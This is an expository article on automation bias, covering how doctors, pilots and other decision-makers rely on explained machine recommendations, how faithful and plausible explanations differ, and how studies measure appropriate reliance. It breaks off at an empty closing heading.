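# How people use explanations of automated recommendations in high-stakes decisions

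## The recommendation, the explanation and the person who decides

A decision-support system is software that informs or advises a person who makes the final decision. Doctors, pilots and security analysts all work with such systems. Many of these systems recommend a single action or answer, which the person can accept or reject. The recommendation often comes with an explanation, which is anything on the screen meant to show why the system made this recommendation and not another, from a coloured patch on an image to a page of argument. Psychologists have studied how people handle automated advice since the 1980s, at first largely in aviation. Computer scientists began studying the subject seriously once advice began to come from machine-learning systems, whose workings nobody can understand simply by inspecting them.

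### A case of suspected pneumonia

In an invented case, a man of 82 comes into hospital struggling to breathe. The doctor opens his chest X-ray, and next to it a decision-support system displays a diagnosis of pneumonia and a recommendation to start antibiotics. A red patch on the X-ray covers the base of the right lung. The system's short explanation, shown below the image, is that the shadow in the right lower lobe is typical of a bacterial infection and that early treatment improves the outcome.

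Apart from the text, the scene resembles the one that Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues showed 457 American clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) was to be the cause. For most patients they also saw a model's ratings, and about half of the clinicians saw a heatmap of the X-ray as well.

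The system produces both its recommendation and the support for it from the X-ray alone. The doctor also has the man's account of his symptoms, her own examination and the laboratory results. Suppose he has swollen ankles, no fever and a high result on a blood test for strain on the heart. These findings point towards heart failure, in which fluid backs up into the lungs and can also cast a shadow on the X-ray. Antibiotics don't treat heart failure, and while everyone waits for them to work, he goes without the right treatment.

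The doctor is also accountable for what happens. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, an early chapter on medical advice programs, doctors are answerable both morally and in law for how their decisions turn out, which is why they need to understand the grounds for a recommendation before they act on it. Being accountable means expecting to have to justify a decision to others and face consequences for it. Here, the doctor might have to justify the decision to a senior colleague on the morning round, the man's family or a court.

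### Relying on advice and checking it

Verification means checking a recommendation against evidence that the system did not produce. Opening the blood results counts, as does looking at the original film with the red overlay switched off. Rereading the text under the X-ray does not count, because the system produced that text.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds, and her student volunteers made both in a simulated flight task. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation although other available information contradicts it. The doctor would make one if she ordered antibiotics with the swollen ankles in plain view. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not point it out. The X-ray system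 rates three diseases, and a blood clot in the lungs is not one of them. If the man has a clot and the doctor never considers it because it isn't on the screen, she has made an omission error.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that the word "bias" applies only when contrary evidence is within reach. If the man's ankles had been normal and the laboratory closed for the night, a doctor who gave antibiotics would have been wrong but not biased. Jovchevski and colleagues would also exclude people whose workload gave them no reasonable chance to look. In what they call weak automation bias, the person never consults the evidence, as when a doctor leaves the blood results unopened. In strong automation bias, the doctor reads the results, sees that they point to heart failure, and orders antibiotics anyway because she thinks the system is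 more likely to be right. They treat the weak form as something close to negligence and the strong form as misplaced deference. The difference matters for explanations because a display that directs a doctor to the blood results may do nothing for one who has already read them and deferred to the system.

Overreliance, a broader term, means accepting wrong recommendations, whatever the other evidence. Underreliance, which means rejecting correct recommendations, also harms patients. A doctor whom the system misled last week may reject its recommendation of antibiotics for a patient who really has pneumonia. Jovchevski and colleagues note that research tracing automation bias to excessive trust has almost entirely ignored underreliance. A separate literature on "algorithm aversion" has documented it. In these studies, people stop using an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it outperforms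 human judgment. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

### Kinds of explanation

Designers can explain a system's recommendation in several ways. To illustrate them all, suppose the system could read the patient's record as well as the X-ray.

| Kind of explanation | What the doctor might see |
|---|---|
| Weighted factors | A list with a bar for each item: shadow at the right lung base (large), age (medium), breathing rate (small) |
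| Highlighted image region | A red patch over the part of the X-ray that contributed most to the rating |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier X-rays that resemble this one, each with its final diagnosis |
| Rules | If one lobe is cloudy and the white-cell count is high, then pneumonia is likely |
| What would have changed the answer | With shadows in both lungs and not just the right, the result would have been heart failure |
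| Written rationale | A paragraph of ordinary prose that argues for pneumonia and for antibiotics |

Some of these exist in systems very similar to the example. The model in *A novel interpretable deep learning model for diagnosis in emergency department dyspnoea* classifies breathless emergency patients in the Swedish region of Halland as having heart failure, obstructive lung disease, pneumonia or another diagnosis. For each visit, it shows the clinician the most important variables from up to five years of health records. In *Deep Neural Network Augments Performance of Junior Residents in Diagnosing COVID-19 Pneumonia*, junior doctors upload a chest X-ray and get a heatmap and the predicted probability of each diagnosis.

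Most pneumonia diagnosis systems that provide explanations do so post hoc, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*. After the model reaches its answer, a separate procedure generates an explanation for the doctor. This lets developers add explanations to models they already have, but the explanation may not match how the model reached its answer.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

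The red patch looks like a reason for the model's output, but it may not be the actual reason. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They complain that researchers often conflate the two.

The text under the X-ray could be very plausible without being faithful to how the program reached its rating. The developers might have trained a second program on radiologists' reports to supply a few sentences for any diagnosis. It would write fluent, medically sound prose about shadows in lower lobes no matter what in the image had produced the rating. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar arrangement, a text generator trained on human explanations, and observe that plausibility dominates while nothing guarantees faithfulness. They suspect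 that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying reasons are the ones that produced the forecast.

Whether an explanation is faithful has to be tested on the model, because inspecting the explanation cannot settle it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness themselves would not need an explanation. In one such test, called erasure, researchers black out the red patch, run the X-ray through the model again and see whether the rating changes. If it barely changes, the patch was not what mattered. Such tests rest on assumptions (erasure treats the parts of an image as if they contributed independently), and any explanation simplifies, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to speak of degrees of faithfulness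 rather than a strict yes or no.

They also warn that a useful explanation is not necessarily faithful to how the system works. Their example is a made-up system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation would signal an error, but the highlights would not show how the system works.

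An explanation can also be faithful to the model and look wrong to an expert, which should be good for safety. Jabbour and colleagues deliberately built some bad models, including one that rated pneumonia as highly likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how that model's heatmap pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density. A doctor who sees the bones highlighted when the question is about the lungs has good reason to distrust the rating, but in the trial such heatmaps did not reliably restore the clinicians' accuracy.

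Language models widen the gap between plausible and faithful explanations because they are best at writing plausible prose. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback may make models explain themselves less faithfully. The problem has persisted through several generations of models. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, since researchers can only measure it through proxies, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

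### Where the hope came from

People wanted machines to give reasons before any of these systems existed. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which bacterium was probably causing an infection and which drug to give. It used several hundred if-then rules that the group had collected from experts. Its first explanation feature was a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of the builders, added a command that displayed the code of the rule currently in use. At their weekly meetings, the group realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor.

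This led to the commands WHY and HOW, which *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, illustrates with a worked consultation. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists what it has already established about the organism, which is rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and able to live with or without oxygen. Then it prints the rule it is applying. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8 out of 1, that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria, the family of *E. coli*. A second WHY moves one step up the chain of reasoning, to why the category is needed. HOW moves down the chain, to how the program established a finding.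 For the point about oxygen, the program names the rule it used and the resulting weights. For the staining test, it replies that the doctor gave the result in answer to question 11.

By the standard of the previous section, these explanations were about as faithful as explanations can be, since the rules on the screen were the rules that the program ran. A doctor could trace the whole chain and find the step she disagreed with, or her own typing mistake. But MYCIN could not explain why a rule was true, because it contained no information about the mechanisms that connect a rule's conditions to its conclusion. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists this gap among the program's failings and describes it as especially serious for teaching.

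Doctors said they wanted explanations. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians to rate what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions ranked first of fifteen items, at 1.42, while never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45. The physicians would accept a fallible adviser, but not one that gave no reasons. More than half of them had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the rest were Stanford doctors who had chosen to return the form, so the sample was not representative of the profession. The survey also did not test whether doctors make better decisions when they get explanations.

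### Two expectations

The early work gives two purposes for explanations, and one is to let people spot errors. Gorry, an MIT researcher whose 1973 essay influenced the MYCIN group, wanted a program to lay out its steps and the facts behind them so that physicians could correct any mistakes they saw. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* discusses a later example, a model that had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This was true in its data, but only because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. A risk score alone would hide the mistake, but a list of factors that showed asthma lowering the risk would make most doctors question the prediction. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes another model, which treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that a patient was about to die.

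American law builds on the same idea. Since 2016, some medical software has been exempt from regulation as a device if it meets certain conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that one condition is that the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation rather than rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, so the X-ray system would count as a device. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration loosened its reading of the law. It will now tolerate software that offers a single recommendation where only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency does not define that phrase.

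The rival expectation is that reasons persuade people whether or not the advice is right. MYCIN's builders listed persuasion among their aims, and Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". This does no harm when the recommendation is sound, but a wrong recommendation can also come with good-sounding reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, calls it plausible that fluent, assured text from generative models makes automation bias more likely, but notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly.

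When the advice is right, the two expectations are hard to tell apart, because a doctor will order the antibiotics whether she understands the reasons or is merely impressed by them. The expectations differ in the case of the man with the swollen ankles. If reasons expose errors, a doctor who sees the red patch and the text should be more likely to notice that the system took no account of his heart than one who sees only the word "pneumonia". If reasons mainly persuade, she should be more likely to give him antibiotics.

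## How to measure whether an explanation helps

Suppose a hospital adds reasons to its system's recommendations, and its doctors then accept more of the recommendations. This alone doesn't show that the doctors are making better decisions, because they may also be accepting more wrong recommendations. To find out, the hospital needs to know how often the system is right. It also needs to measure the follow rate, the share of recommendations that people accept, separately for right and wrong recommendations.

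### From follow rates to accuracy

Take a choice between two answers, such as sending an emergency patient home or keeping them in hospital. A doctor can reach the right answer by accepting a right recommendation or by rejecting a wrong one. Let a be the system's accuracy, f_c the follow rate when the system is correct and f_w the follow rate when it is wrong. Right recommendations that she accepts make up a·f_c of all cases. The system is wrong in 1 − a of cases, and she rejects a share 1 − f_w of those. Adding the two gives

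accuracy = a·f_c + (1 − a)(1 − f_w)

With three or more possible answers, someone who rejects a wrong recommendation can still pick another wrong answer, so the formula gives only an upper limit.

Now suppose the system recommends sending 100 patients home and is right about 80 of them, so a = 0.8. The doctor accepts 85% of the right recommendations (68 patients) and rejects half of the wrong ones (10 patients). She is right about 78 patients, an accuracy of 0.78. She would have done slightly better, with an accuracy of 0.8, by accepting every recommendation.

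The hospital then adds an explanation, and both follow rates rise by 0.10. The doctor now accepts 76 of the 80 right recommendations and rejects 8 of the 20 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 0.84. The gap between her two follow rates is still 0.35, so by the simplest measure she is no better at telling right advice from wrong. Her accuracy rose because she accepted more advice from a system that is usually right.

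Suppose a system is right in a fraction a of its recommendations, and a person becomes more likely to follow both right and wrong recommendations by the same amount d. The person's overall accuracy rises by a·d from the right recommendations and falls by (1 − a)·d from the wrong ones, a net change of d × (2a − 1). With d = 0.10 and a = 0.8, the net change is 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06. If the system is wrong half the time, the net change is zero.

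Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive the same slope of 2a − 1 for people who can't tell right from wrong advice. They also imagine two explanations that each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60% with a system that is right 70% of the time. With the first explanation, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With the second, they follow 90%, and the 10% they reject are also all correct. If a study reported only accuracy, the two explanations would look equally good.

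In a small study, luck can also look like skill. In another of their examples, the system is right in seven of ten cases, and a person who accepts seven of its recommendations at random has an 18% chance of scoring higher than the system.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

Keeping a healthy patient overnight is usually a smaller mistake than sending a sick one home, so we give an unnecessary night a weight of 1 and a wrongful discharge a weight of 5. The table adds a second hypothetical explanation, which doesn't change how often the doctor accepts right recommendations but makes her reject more of the wrong ones.

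| | f_c | f_w | Accuracy | Cost per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 62 |
| Persuasive explanation | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 64 |
| Error-exposing explanation | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 42 |

Without an explanation, the doctor keeps 12 patients unnecessarily and sends home 10 who should have stayed. If a wrongful discharge counts five times as much as an unnecessary stay, the harm score is 12 + 5 × 10 = 62. With the persuasive explanation she makes 16 mistakes instead of 22, but 12 of them are wrongful discharges, so the score rises to 64. When an explanation raises both follow rates equally, it does more harm than good once the worse mistake counts more than a/(1 − a) times as much as the other, where a is the share of recommendations that are correct. Here that threshold is four. The persuasive explanation leads to fewer mistakes than the error-exposing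 one, but the error-exposing one is far better for patients. Schoeffer and colleagues allow for such cases with a score that can penalise accepting wrong advice more heavily than rejecting right advice.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, separates sensitivity from the criterion, two influences on how often people follow recommendations. Right recommendations tend to seem more convincing than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the ranges lie, and so how well the person can tell good advice from bad. The criterion is how convincing a recommendation must be for the person to accept it. An explanation that exposes errors should raise sensitivity, whereas one that merely persuades should lower the criterion, so that the person accepts more advice, both good and bad.

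If both ranges follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity is d′ = z(f_c) − z(f_w), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of the curve. The doctor starts with z(0.85) − z(0.50) = 1.04. With the persuasive explanation, she reaches z(0.95) − z(0.60) = 1.39. The gap in percentage points stays the same, but d′ rises because going from 0.85 to 0.95 takes a larger shift along the curve than going from 0.50 to 0.60. If she had only lowered her criterion until she accepted 95% of right recommendations, she would have accepted 73% of the wrong ones, and her accuracy would have been 0.81. Because d′ and the percentage-point gap can lead to different conclusions, studies should report both follow rates and not just a summary score.

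In several experiments, explanations seem to have changed people's criterion (how readily they accept advice) more than their sensitivity (how well they tell right advice from wrong). In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people recognise wrong advice.

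In an earlier experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues re-examine, participants overrode fewer recommendations when the explanation highlighted features relevant to the task, and more when it highlighted gendered ones. Neither kind of explanation made them better at choosing which recommendations to override.

### Comparing the first answer with the final one

A follow rate has another weakness, which is that a doctor who accepts a recommendation may have held the same view already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before and after they see the advice. They ignore the cases where the first answer and the advice agree, and define two measures for the rest:

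- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the participants saw only the system's answer, and half also saw highlighted the words that had influenced it most. Relative AI reliance was 0.30 without the highlighted words and 0.39 with them, a difference on the border of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 0.72 without them and 0.69 with them, a difference that could easily be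 due to chance.

Without explanations, people who received wrong advice after answering correctly kept their answer 72% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues take this as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice, but it is weak evidence, because people mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. They switched to wrong advice 28% of the time and to right advice only 30% of the time. People given explanations switched to wrong advice 31% of the time and to right advice 39%, so they may have distinguished somewhat between the two, but final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

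Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only listed features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. People switched to correct advice more readily, but they also gave up their own correct answers more readily, as one would expect from a lower criterion for accepting advice.

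Both measures require people to give an answer before they see the recommendation, and many real decisions don't include that step. For example, an X-ray and the automated diagnosis may appear on the screen together. Committing to an answer can also make people less willing to change it, so the method may alter the behaviour it is meant to measure.

### A benchmark for the best possible decision

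Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure how much better people could have done by comparing them with an ideal decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's own first answer and the system's recommendation, and always picks the answer that is more likely to be right. Their lower benchmark is the better of two policies that ignore the details of the case, always trusting the person or always trusting the system. They split the shortfall from the ideal into reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

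Suppose a doctor and a system disagree in ten cases, the system is right in six, and the details of each case are enough to show who is right. The ideal decision-maker gets all ten right. A doctor who always follows the system gets six right, and her whole shortfall is reliance loss, because she follows it too often. A doctor who follows it in six cases chosen at random gets 5.2 right on average. She follows the system as often as she should, but not always in the right cases, so her whole shortfall is discrimination loss.

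Separating how often people follow a system from when they follow it changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with a system's help. Explanations improved their answers when the system was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and Bansal's team suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the system more often than was ideal, but that this hurt their performance far less than following it on the wrong questions. If that is right, explanations that lower people's overall trust would not have helped much, and people needed help to see which answers to doubt. Guo and colleagues estimated the best possible performance from the experiment's own data, which overstates it and so exaggerates the loss, but they reached the same conclusion with a more cautious estimate.

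A reanalysis of Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews found that the system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from consulting the human answers. Such an experiment can hardly show whether explanations help people correct a system, because the people have so little to add.

### What agreement figures conceal

Researchers have not settled on a common measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments published since 2018. Ten counted cases of overreliance and underreliance, ten used measures like those of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme that classifies every combination of first answer, advice and final answer. These approaches can treat the same case differently. If a doctor starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and stays wrong, the plain count includes the case as overreliance,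 but Schemmer and colleagues exclude it. Two papers that report less overreliance may therefore have measured different things.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, applied a whole set of measures to four studies of medical diagnosis. They give the total as 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions, although the groups they describe add up to 314. Endoscopy accounts for 274 of those people and about 12,000 of the decisions, so the pooled results mostly describe endoscopy. The separate results are more informative:

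| Study | Final answers that matched the system's | Matching answers that were wrong | Answers changed after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 81% | 11% | 8% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 79% | 27% | 10% |
| Spine X-rays | 72% | 4% | 24% |
| Knee MRI | 71% | 9% | 6% |

The X-ray and MRI groups agreed with their systems almost equally often, but the X-ray group changed its answers four times as often. The radiologists reading knee scans were right 79% of the time on their own, compared with 80% for their simulated system. On a yes-or-no question, two readers that accurate would agree in about 67% of cases without consulting each other, so a 71% agreement rate is weak evidence of influence. When these radiologists were wrong and the system was right, they usually kept their own answer. The X-ray study had only seven doctors and twelve images, too few to support strong conclusions about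 doctors in general.

Campagner and colleagues also compute how far appropriate reliance exceeds chance, and the pooled score is slightly below zero. This result is less bad than it sounds, because when a clinician is right and the system agrees, the measure counts the case as appropriate only if the clinician's confidence rises. A radiologist who was already certain cannot become more confident, so such a case is not counted as appropriate.

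### How the design of a study shapes its result

In many experiments, people make dozens of similar decisions in a row, and boredom could cause some of the overreliance that researchers find. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues had 47 people guess the occupations of 50 people from short biographies, with one wrong recommendation in every block of five. Over the series, participants generally spent less time on each biography and accepted more wrong recommendations. Splitting the work into ten short sessions, at least an hour apart, did not reduce overreliance. But participants found it annoying to have so many sessions, and each of the four groups had only about a dozen people, so Zhang and colleagues leave open whether tedium or growing trust caused the overreliance.

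Experimenters also tend to make systems fail far more often than a hospital would tolerate, because they need enough errors to study. The system in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that it was right only half the time. This is useful because at a = 0.5 people can't raise their accuracy just by accepting more advice, but the accuracy figures don't carry over to ordinary use. A reader can put a realistic value of a into the formula, but the follow rates may change too. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people follow highly accurate systems too much and less accurate ones too little. Meta-analyses that pool accuracy across experiments have the same problem.

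In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers, and in seven the system was simulated. The hotel-review participants earned a fixed payment plus 12 cents for each correct answer. Their answers did not affect a patient, they were not accountable to anyone, and they may have had little of the knowledge that lets a professional spot a bad recommendation.

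Some studies do not measure decisions at all. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues warn against two substitutes in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). A proxy task is an artificial exercise used in place of the real decision, such as predicting the system's answer. A doctor could become very good at predicting when a system will answer "pneumonia" and still not notice when that answer is wrong. A subjective measure is a rating, such as how much people trust the system or how useful they find its explanations.

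Ratings of trust and reliance are easy to collect, but they track behaviour poorly. In the hotel-review experiment, people with and without explanations gave the system almost the same trust ratings, 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7, even though those with explanations switched to correct advice more often. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's stated reliance on a system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. People who reported relying on the system more also used its explanations more and the underlying evidence less. A high rating may therefore come from people who read the system's reasons and did little checking of their own.

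## Why people follow wrong recommendations

People follow wrong recommendations even when the system gives no reasons for them, and explanations can strengthen or weaken this tendency. Skitka's experiment for NASA is especially useful for understanding the tendency itself, because her volunteers always had the correct answer in front of them.

### A simulated flight with a fallible aid

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their plane passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Skitka told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

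The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction at another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Of the 39 students in this analysis, nine followed all six and one followed none.

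The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. But a student who always followed the aid and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88. Students with the aid responded correctly to between five and six of the twelve events where it failed, but incorrectly to five of the 88 where it was correct, so their own monitoring added almost nothing to their score.

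On average, the students underestimated the aid, so excessive trust does not seem to fully explain why they followed its wrong instructions. They thought it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, but both figures were 94%. Trust did matter to some extent. Skitka's table of correlations shows that students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer wrong instructions, although her text describes the opposite relationship. Still, the students on average expected nearly one instruction in five to be wrong, and they followed two thirds of the wrong ones even though accurate gauges were on the same screen.

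### Not looking, or looking and not believing

The flight task could not show whether the students failed to look at the gauges or looked and gave them too little weight. The aid's wrong instructions always called for action and the gauges often called for none, so the students may also have followed the aid because people prefer doing something to doing nothing. Skitka therefore wrote three scenarios in which nobody could overlook the contrary information.

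In the airplane scenario, 70 students imagined being a pilot who hears a bang and smells smoke. The flight computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student made the choice 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges and with the nearest airport near or far. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Students generally followed the more reliable source and had no clear preference when the two were equally reliable.

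The other two scenarios tested the preference for action. In one, a new car's computer warned half of the 69 students that the engine had no oil pressure and recommended stopping, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed the problem and the computer found none. Students tended to side with whichever source indicated that they should stop, even if it was the less reliable one, but only when they imagined being in a safe neighbourhood. In the other scenario, 61 students decided whether to shut down a nuclear reactor. They leaned towards the computer when it recommended a shutdown (0.36) and towards the gauges when those indicated the need for one (−0.38). The preference for shutting down was stronger when a leak could have harmed people nearby.

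Skitka concludes that people do not discount other information once they have it, and that in the flight task they mostly failed to look at it. A preference for action may explain why students followed some of the wrong instructions, but it cannot explain why they missed events, since missing an event meant doing nothing.

Her conclusion is encouraging for designers, because getting someone to look at a gauge is easier than changing how much they believe it. But the scenarios removed everything that makes looking difficult. The students had no joystick to handle and no time limit. They also knew exactly how reliable each source was, whereas nobody tells a doctor that a blood test is right 90% of the time and the X-ray system 80%. People who weigh evidence sensibly in written scenarios may still discount it at work.

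### Handing over responsibility

Students could also have treated the monitoring as the aid's job. After the flights, those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" had missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). This is suggestive, but a student who had been obeying the aid for an hour might agree with that statement whatever their original reason for obeying it.

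If people relax because something else is watching, adding a second person may not help much. Skitka tested this with 48 students flying alone and 48 pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, but only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to do. The pairs missed about as many events and followed about as many wrong instructions as the students flying alone. Across the whole study, the averages were 1.85 missed events out of six and 3.25 wrong instructions followed out of six.

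Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each one made a significant difference. The only measure that helped was explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Students who received this training followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but they missed just as many events.

### Attention and false memory

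Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the existing experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed a model centred on attention. They define complacency as monitoring an automated system too little. It occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention, as the joystick task did in Skitka's study. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias depends on similar processes, and that its strength varies with the person, the situation and the system. They found both problems in experts as well as novices.

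They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is a little more hopeful. Students who had learned about the errors followed a third fewer wrong instructions, though they still followed 43% of them.

People can also look at a gauge without taking in what it shows, and they may not realise this afterwards. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier, who worked with Skitka on the NASA research, and her colleagues had pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A doctor could likewise sincerely recall a blood result that supported pneumonia when no such result existed. Asking people whether they checked the evidence is therefore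 a poor way to find out whether they did.

### How far expertise protects

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

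| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But they resisted far more of the wrong suggestions than less experienced radiologists did, and accepted about as many of the right ones. This means they were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones (higher sensitivity, in signal detection theory), not just more sceptical. The inexperienced group may have accepted right and wrong suggestions about equally often.

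These figures compare images with right suggestions to images with wrong ones, so they do not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without suggestions. An experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* did compare people with and without advice, but on a much simpler task. Participants classified images by their mix of dark and light cells, and a simulated system gave wrong advice whenever 60% of the cells were dark. People working alone misclassified 4% of those images, while people who received the wrong advice without any warning about errors misclassified 35%.

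Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers searched brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On scans where the system raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when they worked alone but only 23% when they saw the alarm. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, too few to show that experts are immune.

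In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with a system's estimate on the screen. The screen also showed example images and marked the cells the system had detected, so the experts saw slightly more than a bare recommendation. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a common kind of DNA test.

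In 67 of the 560 aided assessments, the expert switched from their earlier estimate to one on the system's side of the 25% line. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and created one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report those 38 cases as a 7% rate of automation bias. Overall, though, the system reduced the experts' typical error from about 14 percentage points to 12.

The 7% cannot be compared with the 65% in Skitka's experiment, because it is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the system was right or the expert had already been wrong, while Skitka's figure is a share of wrong instructions only. Also, no group repeated the task without the system, so some of the 38 changes may have occurred because experts sometimes judge a borderline image differently the second time.

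The experts had a ten-second countdown for each image in half of the cases. They made 19 of these errors with the countdown and 19 without it, but the errors were larger with it. Their estimates averaged 27.8 percentage points from the truth, compared with 19.4 without the countdown. The experts also moved further towards the system's estimates when they were short of time. More experienced experts moved less.

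### A minute to decide

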